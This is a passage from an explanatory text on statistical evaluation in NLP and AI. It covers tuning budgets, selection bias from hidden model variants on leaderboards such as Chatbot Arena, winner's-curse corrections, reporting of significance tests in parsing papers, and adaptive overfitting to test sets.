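| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 24 million | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 62.4 | 54 million | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues thought the other designs gained less because their developers had already tuned them more thoroughly, but could not rule out that their own setup favored LSTMs. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported an even lower perplexity of 57.3 with a well-tuned LSTM.

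Settings borrowed from another dataset can also handicap a baseline. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a one-layer LSTM's score improved from 76.3 with settings chosen on the Penn Treebank to 65.9 with settings chosen on WikiText-2 itself. On a third dataset, where models predict single characters, the LSTM only tied with the highway network. Neither matched the best published score, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long.

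With so many trials, the tuner might have picked a lucky run. To check, Melis and colleagues retrained the winning settings with new random seeds. The selected runs' validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, luck would have made the best run more than three standard deviations better than average, so most of the settings were evidently worse than the winners. Melis and colleagues considered a perplexity gap of 1.0 robust for models trained this way. The LSTM led the NAS cell by 1.4, which is only a little more than that.

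### The expected best score for a given budget

Since the winner can depend on how many settings each side tries, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve instead of a single number. The curve gives the expected best development score after n random trials, and researchers can compute it from the N trials they have already run:

E[best of n] = Σ v · ( F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ )

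The sum runs over the distinct scores v. F(v) is the share of the N trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) is the share that scored less than v. The bracketed term is the probability that v is the best of n scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the N trials.

In an invented example with five trials of each parser, parser A scored 95.2, 95.3, 95.4, 95.5 and 95.6, and parser B scored 93.6, 94.6, 95.2, 95.5 and 95.9. For n = 2, the weight on B's top score is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the weight on its second-best is 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28, and so on.

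| Trials n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser A | 95.40 | 95.48 | 95.52 | 95.54 | 95.56 |
| Parser B | 94.96 | 95.40 | 95.58 | 95.68 | 95.74 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and B is better with three or more. Reporting only the best scores, 95.6 and 95.9, would hide this.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula tends to give values that are too low, and that bootstrap confidence intervals based on it are unreliable. In the example, B's expected best with five draws from five trials is 95.74 instead of 95.9, because drawing with replacement can miss the top score. Averaging the best score over every set of n different trials removes the bias. For n = 2 this gives 95.50 for A and 95.51 for B, so B is already level with A at two trials.

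Dodge and colleagues found similar crossings in real comparisons. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear method, and a convolutional neural network on the task of sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network did after that. The best scores were 39.8 percent for logistic regression and 40.5 percent for the network. Another experiment compared ways of using ELMo, an early pretrained language model. Keeping ELMo's weights fixed worked best with a budget of between six hours and a day, while adjusting them worked best with ten days.

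The curve can also indicate how much tuning it would take to match a published score. Dodge and colleagues found that the expected best score for BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, reached the published one after 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper had not reported its tuning. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence implies another, the number of trials needed ranged from 2 for a word-overlap baseline to 20 for the newly proposed model.

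These comparisons depend on the range of settings searched. Researchers already know good ranges for familiar models, so an equal number of trials does not always mean equal effort. A comparison with unequal budgets can still be trusted when the system with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would only have increased its lead. If the other system wins, the cause could be the system, the budget or both.

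### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select the best of their attempts on the leaderboard itself. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses against the others. A language model that leads another by 100 points on this scale is expected to win about 64 percent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points about 51 percent.

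Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants ahead of its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the Arena.

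To measure the effect, they simulated a provider that tests many variants and keeps the best. The size of the gain is unclear, because the summary of results gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Those gains imply standard deviations between variants of about 65 and 27 points, so the two results cannot come from the same simulation.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

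LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and said this gain fades as new users vote. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of variance, and that the simulation conflates finding a truly better variant with finding a lucky one.

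The disagreement about luck is smaller than it looks, because the number of votes at the time of selection explains most of the gap between the two estimates. The intervals for the identical copies extend about 21 points on either side, which suggests a standard error of about 11 for each copy. A difference of 17 points between two copies is therefore only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, as LMArena argued. But with the same number of votes, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. Both results fit the formula for the expected maximum.

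New votes reduce this bias only gradually if the earlier votes still count. Suppose a provider selects a variant whose score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. After 2,000 new votes, a score based on all 5,000 would still be about 7 points too high. A score based only on the new votes would have no selection bias. LMArena said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes were in, but only for providers that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

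The other effect, which does not fade, is that a provider that tries 27 variants will probably find one that Arena users really do prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7* calls this part of a benchmark's job, which is fair if readers want to know how good the released model is, but misleading if they want to compare the companies' methods. For that comparison, this is unequal tuning again, with the leaderboard used as the development set. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one when only the weaker family's developer gets to choose among variants.

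A reported score must also come from the model that people can use. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry. In response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena emphasized that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison objected that this does not address the main problem, because a company that can test dozens of models and hide the losing scores has an incentive to game the ranking.

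### How many hidden attempts a lead can withstand

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so they usually cannot correct for that number. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate the largest number of hidden variants at which a published lead would still be significant.

Their null hypothesis is that none of the provider's k variants is truly better than a fixed competitor. Let z be the observed lead divided by its standard error. The probability of a lead at least this large is greatest when all the variants are exactly as good as the competitor, and it is then

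p = 1 − E[ Φ( (z − √r G) / √(1 − r) )ᵏ ], with r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b) / (2 − 2ρ_b)

Here G is a standard normal variable, ρ_w is the correlation between the scores of two variants, and ρ_b is the correlation between the scores of a variant and the competitor. When the variants are nearly identical, picking the best one inflates the score only slightly. When ρ_b is 0.5, 27 variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are. In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the threshold for z is therefore between about 2.3 and 2.8, compared with 1.64 without hidden variants and 2.90 with a Bonferroni correction for 27 tests.

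The correlation has to be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 questions from MMLU and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When all the questions were pooled, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. But when the two tests were given equal weight, as on a leaderboard that averages them, the smaller GSM8K contributed 91 percent of the variance. The versions' results were much less correlated on GSM8K, so the correlation of the average scores was only 0.46. The right value also depends on what counts as an independent observation. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects as the units of sampling, the correlation of the average scores rose to 0.92.

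They applied the method to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighboring models from different providers, only 3 were significant before any correction for hidden variants, and the median z was 0.17. Ordinary one-sided tests would find about 20 significant leads by chance if every pair were equally good, but the count here was lower because sorting places models with nearly equal scores next to each other. After correction for 27 hidden variants, one lead remained significant under Bonferroni and none under the new method with a correlation of at least 0.56.

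The next table shows those three leads and two from the leaderboard's second version, all assuming 27 hidden variants. The last column also allows for error in the estimated correlations and standard errors.

| Version and rank | z | No correction | Bonferroni | Yang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 1st | 2.61 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| First version, 2nd | 3.26 | Significant | Significant | Not applicable |
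| First version, 3rd | 1.81 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Second version, 1st | 2.44 | Significant | Not significant | Not applicable |
| Second version, 4th | 3.01 | Significant | Significant | Significant |

"Not applicable" means that the assumed correlation is outside the range the model can handle, which happens when the competitor's answers are very similar to the leader's. It is not evidence against the lead, and Bonferroni is still valid in these cases.

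The first-place lead on the first version is the most sensitive to the assumptions. Under Bonferroni, it would remain statistically significant with up to 11 hidden variants. Under the new method, with a correlation of at least 0.56 and after all the adjustments, it would remain significant with only up to 8. It would remain significant with 27 only if the correlation between any two variants were at least 0.85.

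The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and nobody knows how many variants were tested for these entries. The method also assumes that the provider fixed its list of variants before seeing any scores. A provider that uses each result to design the next variant can gain more than the calculation allows for.

### Correcting the score of the visible winner

The winner's curse affects a leaderboard even if nobody hides any results. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of every listed model on every task to estimate how much luck inflates the score at each position.

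1. Draw m of the N tasks at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
2. Rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. For each position, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences for each position and multiply by √(m/N).
5. Subtract the result from the published score at that position.

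Each resample contains fewer than N tasks because an ordinary bootstrap would count the leader's lucky margin as a real difference. Smaller samples are noisier, so closely matched models swap ranks more often, as they would on new tasks. The final multiplication scales the estimate back to the full benchmark.

The same samples show how stable the ranking is. Each model gets an interval covering at least 80 percent of the ranks it received, and neighboring models share a tier if all their intervals have at least one rank in common. Xu and colleagues applied both calculations to 14 benchmarks of software engineering, customer service and general question answering.

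| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.80 | 75.71 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.47 | 35.84 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 43.43 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
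| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.72 | 85.61 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.81 | 67.91 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

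Only two of the 14 benchmarks have a sole leader, and with 95 percent intervals, only pooled LiveBench does. The correction exceeds one point on seven benchmarks and is largest on the two with 50 tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tie for first place, and each came first in about 30 percent of the samples. The third-placed system came first in 26 percent. The size of the top tier is less certain than the correction. It grows from 13 systems to 24 with 95 percent intervals, and shrinks to 4 if tasks from the same software project count as a group. The correction for first place stays between 1.1 and 1.2 points under all three ways of grouping tasks that Xu and colleagues tried. (The table shows 0.9 because the tied leaders share the average of the corrections for first and second place.)

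The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a claim to the best result needs a lead larger than the estimated inflation. This warning is useful, but it does not show that the seven gains were due to chance, because the previous leader's score was also inflated and the correction comes from a list of models that was complete only in 2026. A paired test between the new and old leaders would assess each gain more directly.

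To check the correction, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored the winner on the other half. The winner's average error fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They also compared four corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every system's true score. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which measures how far a single winner's score typically is from its true value.

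| Correction | Average bias of the winner's score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinking all scores toward the average (empirical Bayes) | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated splitting into halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |

Their method removes 85 percent of the bias but only about a fifth of the typical error, because the effect of luck on any one benchmark remains unknown. It can also overcorrect when the leader is far ahead. In a simulated contest between two models with true scores of 50 and 60 percent, selection inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

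A larger benchmark reduces both problems, but slowly. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, and Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 10,000 tasks to reduce the inflation to a quarter of a point. Their correction does not account for hidden variants, differences between repeated runs, or test questions that leaked into training data.

### What to disclose

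Readers can judge a selected score only if they know what it was selected from. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a major NLP conference, and found that 74 percent gave the best settings but only 10 percent gave the number of trials and 8 percent the ranges searched. A paper or leaderboard entry should report:

- the number of configurations tried for the new system and for each baseline, with the ranges and the search method
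- the number of training runs of each configuration, with the mean and standard deviation of their scores
- the number of evaluations on the test set or leaderboard, including private and withdrawn ones
- the rule for choosing the reported system, the data it used and whether the researchers fixed it in advance
- the selected system's score on data that played no part in the choice.

A parsing paper can report this in a few sentences. The researchers might write that they tried 40 random settings of each parser, chose the setting with the highest LAS on section 22, retrained the parser with that setting and five new seeds, and evaluated each of the five runs once on section 23. They would then report the mean of the five runs as the method's result. If they also release the run that did best on section 22, they can report its section 23 score separately.

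Leaderboard operators can enforce some of this. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. By the formula for the expected maximum, going from 27 equally good variants to 3 would cut the gain from luck by more than half. Yang and Chen propose that operators ask providers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results, since the number alone is hard to verify. Operators can avoid relying on what providers declare by rescoring the chosen model on new questions or on votes cast after its release. That score has no selection bias, however many variants the provider tried.

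## Reading significance marks in a parsing paper

Parsing papers often report significance tests with a symbol next to a score. An asterisk or dagger usually means that the score differs significantly from a reference score in the same table. The reference is normally the baseline or the paper's own main system, and the caption should identify it. The symbol doesn't show whether two scores differ significantly from each other when neither is the reference.

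### One symbol, several conventions

In *Working Hard or Hardly Working*, Fisch, Guo and Barzilay (2019) used a dagger to mark differences that are *not* significant. They tested whether a parser performs better on an unfamiliar language when given information about that language's typology, meaning general features such as whether subjects come before verbs. Their main table compares a baseline parser with four ways of supplying this information, on 15 languages. Only 5 of the 60 differences have a dagger, so marking the exceptions keeps the table readable.

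A reader used to asterisks could easily mistake those five scores for the successes. The 55 unmarked scores also include significant losses, with 42 above the baseline and 13 below it. One of the 13 is for Persian, where typological features from a linguistic database lowered UAS from 53.87 to 45.14.

Other papers use different symbols for better and worse. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, ranked translation systems by two scores and marked those significantly better or worse than a named system. For Japanese to English, NiuTrans scored significantly higher than the named system on BLEU, 26.6 to 25.5. On chrF, which compares short character sequences, the two did not differ significantly. A mark therefore applies only to the score in its own column.

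Some authors also use more marks for lower p-values. Dozat's 2019 dissertation, *Arc-Factored Biaffine Dependency Parsing*, uses one asterisk for p-values below 0.05 and three for those below 0.001. More asterisks mean stronger evidence, not a larger effect. One change to a part-of-speech tagger raised accuracy by 0.17 points and has one asterisk, while a change to the parser raised LAS by 0.13 points and has three.

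### What a mark needs beside it

To interpret a mark, a reader needs to know the reference and five other things:

- the test, and whether it was paired
- the threshold, and whether the test was one-sided or two-sided
- the unit (words, sentences or articles)
- the number of training runs, and how the test combined them
- the correction for multiple comparisons, or a statement that there was none.

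Fisch and colleagues give most of this information in their caption. They used a paired permutation test on individual words, with a threshold of 0.05, and averaged their scores over three random seeds. They do not say how they used the three runs in the test. They also mention no correction for multiple comparisons, although 60 tests at that threshold would produce about three false positives if typology made no difference.

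A paper can usually explain its significance test in one or two sentences. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) uses a 95 percent bootstrap interval with 10,000 samples and calls a difference significant if the interval excludes zero. The NeurIPS submission checklist, reproduced in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the main claims. It also asks authors to state their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors, and to say whether error bars show one standard error or two.

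### Nineteen asterisks

Dozat and Manning (2016) provide much less information in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, the source of the deep biaffine parser, which scores every word in a sentence as a possible head for every other word. They marked significant differences with asterisks but did not name the test, threshold, unit, number of runs or any correction. The version published in 2017 compares the default parser with 14 variants on section 23. Dozat's dissertation repeats the results, also without naming the test.

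The default parser scored 95.75 UAS and 94.22 LAS. It processes the sentence with a three-layer recurrent network that has 400 dimensions per layer in each direction. The table shows how far each variant scored above or below the default.

| Variant | UAS difference | LAS difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without hidden layers | −0.01 | −0.22* |
| Same, with more dropout | −0.02 | −0.17* |
| Same, with 300 dimensions | −0.12* | −0.36* |
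| Older feedforward classifier | −0.22* | −0.31* |
| 300 dimensions | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| 200 dimensions | −0.20* | −0.33* |
| Two layers | −0.13* | −0.24* |
| Four layers | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| GRU cells instead of LSTM cells | −2.57* | −3.14* |
| Simplified LSTM cells | −0.08 | −0.16* |
| No word dropout | −0.01 | −0.14* |
| No tag dropout | −0.47* | −0.62* |
| No part-of-speech tags | +0.02 | −0.31* |
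| Standard optimizer setting | −0.22* | −0.31* |

Nineteen of the 28 differences have an asterisk, including every drop in LAS. The smallest marked differences are 0.12 points in UAS and 0.14 in LAS. The largest unmarked difference is 0.08 points, in UAS.

These figures give some idea of which test was used. Section 23 has about 50,000 words without punctuation, so 0.12 points is 60 words. McNemar's test would find that difference significant at the two-sided 0.05 level only if one parser was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 940 words, or 1.9 percent of the words. That is possible for two versions of one parser. A test on whole sentences would normally require even closer agreement. If its standard error were 37 percent larger, as in the earlier invented example, the limit would be about 500 words. The asterisks are therefore easier to explain with a word-level or one-sided test,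 but we cannot tell from them which test was used.

Random variation between training runs is also a concern for the smallest differences. If the biaffine parser's UAS varied as little between runs as the stack-pointer parser's, two runs of the biaffine parser would differ by more than 0.11 points about one time in twenty, and a gap of 0.12 is only just above that threshold.

If there were no real differences, 28 independent tests would produce an average of 1.4 false positives, far fewer than the 19 asterisks. Most of the asterisks must therefore reflect real differences between the trained parsers. A Bonferroni correction for 28 tests would raise the required gap by about 59 percent. If the smallest marked gaps were only just significant, and all pairs of parsers disagreed about equally often, the required gaps would become 0.19 points of UAS and just over 0.22 points of LAS, and six of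 the 19 asterisks would disappear.

### Comparisons the marks do not cover

Dozat concludes from these results that networks with three or four layers are significantly better than those with two, and that increasing the dimensions from 200 to 300 or 400 helps significantly. The asterisks cover only comparisons between the default parser and each variant, not between four layers and two or between 300 dimensions and 200. Both conclusions are probably right, since those gaps are larger than several of the marked ones, but the table does not establish them.

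The 2016 version has a similar problem. Its marks compare models with the one that scored highest on the development data. Dozat and Manning wrote that a simplified biaffine classifier, with a UAS of 95.14, significantly outperformed an older kind of classifier, with 94.96. But the marks show only that the older classifier differed significantly from the best model, at 95.24, and that the simplified one did not. Both results can be true without a significant difference between the two classifiers.

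A significant difference can also have a cause other than the one named in the row. The GRU, a simpler kind of recurrent cell, scored 2.57 UAS points lower than the default parser, but Dozat suspected that the heavy dropout that suited the default parser was too strong for the GRU. The gap might have been much smaller with settings chosen for the GRU. The older feedforward classifier needed too much memory to train at its normal size, so Dozat reduced its hidden layer to 200 units, and its asterisks apply to that smaller version.

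The 300-dimensional variant shows how a significant result can fail to hold on new sentences. According to a footnote, the 400-dimensional default was significantly better on the development data. On the test set, section 23, the smaller parser was ahead by 0.07 points in UAS and 0.02 in LAS, and it parsed 460 sentences per second instead of 411. The winner's curse is a likely explanation, because the developers had chosen the default settings by their development scores. The test-set difference is not significant, so these results support at most the conclusion that the two sizes are about equally accurate.

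The comparison with other researchers' parsers, which most readers care about, has no significance marks. On the 3.3.0 conversion, the biaffine parser scored 95.74 UAS and 94.08 LAS. Kuncoro and colleagues had reported 95.8 and 94.6 for a more complex parser. A paired test needs the outputs of both parsers, not just a score copied from another paper.

The scores alone can still settle one of the two differences. If the two parsers never made a mistake on the same word, exactly one of them would have the correct head and label on about 5,660 words. The LAS gap of 0.52 points is about 260 words, which gives

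z = 260 / √5,660 = 3.5

If the parsers shared any mistakes, z would be larger. The biaffine parser's LAS is therefore significantly lower by McNemar's test, and it would still be if the standard error were 37 percent larger. The UAS gap of about 0.06 points is only 30 words. It would be significant only if there were no more than about 230 words that only one of the parsers got right, which is very unlikely for two unrelated designs.

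### Tuning on the less popular conversion

Dozat and Manning chose their settings on development data converted with version 3.5.0 of the Stanford converter to reduce overfitting to version 3.3.0, which more papers used as a benchmark. They also compared the 14 variants on the 3.5.0 test set, and used 3.3.0 for the comparison with other parsers.

Choosing the settings on version 3.5.0 can keep them from fitting the peculiarities of the version 3.3.0 conversion. If version 3.3.0 labels a certain construction in an unusual way, settings tuned on it might suit that labeling, and the resulting score would overstate how well the design handles other dependency schemes.

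Tuning on a different version of the conversion cannot prevent the settings from overfitting the sentences in section 22, because both versions start from the same trees. A rare word in section 22 is equally rare in both, and if an annotator attached a phrase to the wrong verb, both conversions will usually contain the mistake. Section 23 protects the final score from this kind of overfitting because it contains different sentences, and it would do so even if the developers had tuned on version 3.3.0.

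For the same reason, the 3.5.0 test set cannot substitute for a second development set. If researchers chose a variant because it did well on section 23 in one conversion, its score on section 23 in the other would also be inflated, probably by almost as much. The default parser's UAS was 95.75 on one conversion and 95.74 on the other, as one would expect if the two conversions assign mostly the same heads, though similar averages do not prove that they do.

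There is some evidence that Dozat and Manning did not choose their settings by test-set score. They kept the default even though the 300-dimensional and four-layer variants both had a higher UAS on the 3.5.0 test set and neither had a lower LAS. But anyone who now adopts 300 dimensions because of the published table is using section 23 to choose a setting, whichever conversion they report.

Results on other text are better evidence against overfitting to these sentences. The biaffine parser's UAS was 1.7 to 4.2 points higher than that of an earlier parser by Andor and colleagues in Catalan, Chinese, Czech, German and Spanish, and a good fit to English newspaper sentences could not produce those gains.

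### Twenty runs per variant

Two years later, in *Simpler but More Accurate Semantic Dependency Parsing*, Dozat and Manning (2018) tested design choices in a way that accounted for random variation between training runs. They adapted the biaffine parser to semantic dependencies, which represent relations of meaning and allow a word to have several heads. In "Mary wants to buy a book", "Mary" depends on both "wants" and "buy".

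They trained twenty models of the basic parser and twenty of each variant, then compared the scores with rank-sum tests. They report each result as W, here the number of pairs of runs, out of 400, in which the basic parser scored higher. A W of at least 273 is significant at the two-sided 0.05 level.

Only three of the nine variants were significantly worse, and all three results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. Dozat and Manning write that the other variants, especially two of them, had appeared to make a difference during tuning. Someone who stopped there, after a few runs of each design, would have credited the architecture with gains that were not significant over twenty runs.

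Dozat repeated the experiment for the dissertation, with a parser that also received each word's dictionary form. The 2018 experiment used shortened training runs, and the dissertation does not mention this restriction. The table gives W for each change with a reported value in at least one of the two experiments.

| Change to the basic parser | W in the 2018 paper | W in the dissertation |
|---|---|---|
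| No hidden layer in the edge classifier | 339 | 389 |
| No hidden layer in the label classifier | 307 | 396.5 |
| Simplified ("diagonal") edge classifier | 388 | 384 |
| ReLU function in the edge classifier | 269 | 386 |
| No linear terms in the edge classifier | Not significant | 266 |

The edge classifier decides which words to connect, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative values with zero. The effect of using ReLU in this classifier was not quite significant in the first experiment (p = 0.063) but clearly harmful in the second (p < 0.001). Running twenty seeds made the first result reliable for that parser and training schedule, but not for a slightly different setup.

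The second experiment also shows that a statistically significant difference can be small. Several W values are close to the maximum of 400, which means the basic parser scored higher in nearly every pair of runs. Yet the largest drop in the median score was only 0.3 points of F1, which many users would never notice.

### One difference per treebank

Elsewhere in the dissertation, Dozat names the tests and treats each treebank as one observation. For each treebank in the CoNLL competitions, Dozat computes the difference in score between two versions of the system, then applies a t-test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to those differences. Because each treebank has its own trained parsers, one lucky run has little effect on the result.

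In one of these tests, part-of-speech tags helped parsers only when the tags were accurate enough. On a version of LAS that counts only content words, parsers that used Dozat's own tagger scored on average 1.35 points higher than parsers without tags. Parsers that used tags from a weaker program, UDPipe, scored 0.21 points lower than parsers without tags, but this difference was not significant.

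Another experiment gave the parser explicit information about word order and distance. A component that predicts whether a word's head lies to its left or right raised LAS by an average of 0.06 points (p < 0.05). One that predicts the distance to the head raised it by 0.13 points (p < 0.001), and the two together raised it by 0.20 (p < 0.001). On a single test set, a gain of 0.06 points would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, but results from dozens of treebanks can show that it is consistent.

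These tests are evidence that a change tends to help across languages, a broader claim than the asterisks on section 23 support. But they treat every treebank as independent, and the competitions included several treebanks for some languages, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

### How often papers test at all

Omissions like those in the 2017 biaffine paper were typical at the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) examined the long papers from the 2017 ACL conference and that year's papers in TACL, the ACL's journal.

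| | ACL 2017 | TACL 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with experiments | 180 | 33 |
| Reported a significance test | 63 (35%) | 18 (55%) |
| Reported a test without naming it | 21 | 3 |
| Used an unsuitable test | 6 | 0 |
| Needed a correction for several datasets | 110 | 19 |
| Made such a correction | 3 | 4 |

Dror and colleagues counted unsuitable tests strictly, including any t-test on a classification task, even when the score was plain accuracy. On a large test set, a paired t-test on right and wrong answers gives almost the same result as McNemar's test, so some of those six papers may have reached the correct conclusion. The 24 papers that did not name their test are a bigger problem, because nobody can check whether it was suitable. The survey also provides little evidence about parsing, since only four of its papers used UAS and LAS.

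Dror and colleagues also noticed that many papers used "significant" to mean "large" or "important". So in a paper that reports no test, a "significant improvement" may be only the authors' opinion of its size.

Marie and colleagues examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the share with a significance test peaked at 65 percent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. The decline may be partly because more researchers copied scores from earlier papers. Few papers included copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40 percent did in 2019 and 2020.

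Scores copied from other papers can also be incomparable. Marie and colleagues processed the output of one Japanese-to-English system in several common ways before scoring it. The BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8, although the translations had not changed. Different dependency conversions cause the same problem in parsing.

In another experiment, they replaced one sentence of that system's output with a single word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the paired bootstrap found no significant difference. About 37 percent of the redrawn test sets left out the altered sentence, and on those the two outputs were identical. The 6.8-point gap, large enough to impress most readers, came entirely from that sentence.

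In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six major conferences between 2018 and 2024, and reported that few used statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the share as 16 percent, counting any use of uncertainty estimates or tests to compare results. These papers present new benchmarks rather than new systems, so their rate is not directly comparable with the 35 percent at ACL in 2017. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the figure does not show how often AI developers test the differences they announce.

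## How repeated use of a test set can mislead in theory

Ordinary p-values do not account for adaptive overfitting to a test set that a field has reused for years. Work on adaptive data analysis, where earlier results guide later analyses of the same data, shows how much harm such reuse can do in the worst case and how a leaderboard can limit that harm.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose researchers fix k models before anyone scores them on a test set of n independent items. Each score is then an average of n right-or-wrong outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the model's true accuracy. For one model,

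P( |score − true accuracy| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The table shows this margin in percentage points for δ = 0.05, that is, with 95 percent confidence that every score is within it.

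| Models k | 50,000 items | 2,400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 6.0 |

The margin depends on the number of models only through a logarithm, so going from a thousand models to a million widens it by less than a third.

For section 23, the last column applies to the share of sentences parsed entirely correctly. The middle column would apply to UAS only if the roughly 50,000 scored words were independent. Both margins are much larger than the gains parsing papers report, such as the stack-pointer parser's 0.13-point UAS gain over the published biaffine score.

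The formula gives a wider margin than necessary because it holds for any accuracy, and scores near 100 percent vary less. For 1,000 parsers with a true UAS of 95 percent, a normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction gives a margin of 0.4 points instead of 1.0. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with exact probabilities for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. With 50,000 test images and a true accuracy of 75.6 percent, up to 257,397 models can be tested with 95 percent confidence that all of them score within one point of their true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality allows only about 550.

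### When earlier scores guide the next model

Hoeffding's inequality applies when the model is fixed and the test items are drawn at random. Once a researcher has used test scores to build a model, the inequality no longer applies to that model, which may do better on those items than on new ones.

In an extreme case, a test set has 2,400 yes-or-no questions. A team submits "yes" for every question, then changes one answer at a time. The score rises if the change was right and falls if it was wrong, so after 2,401 submissions the team knows every correct answer. Its next submission scores 100 percent, although the team has learned nothing that would help with a new question.

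Blum and Hardt (2015) gave a faster construction in *The Ladder* that uses earlier scores only once. The hidden labels are random, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%.

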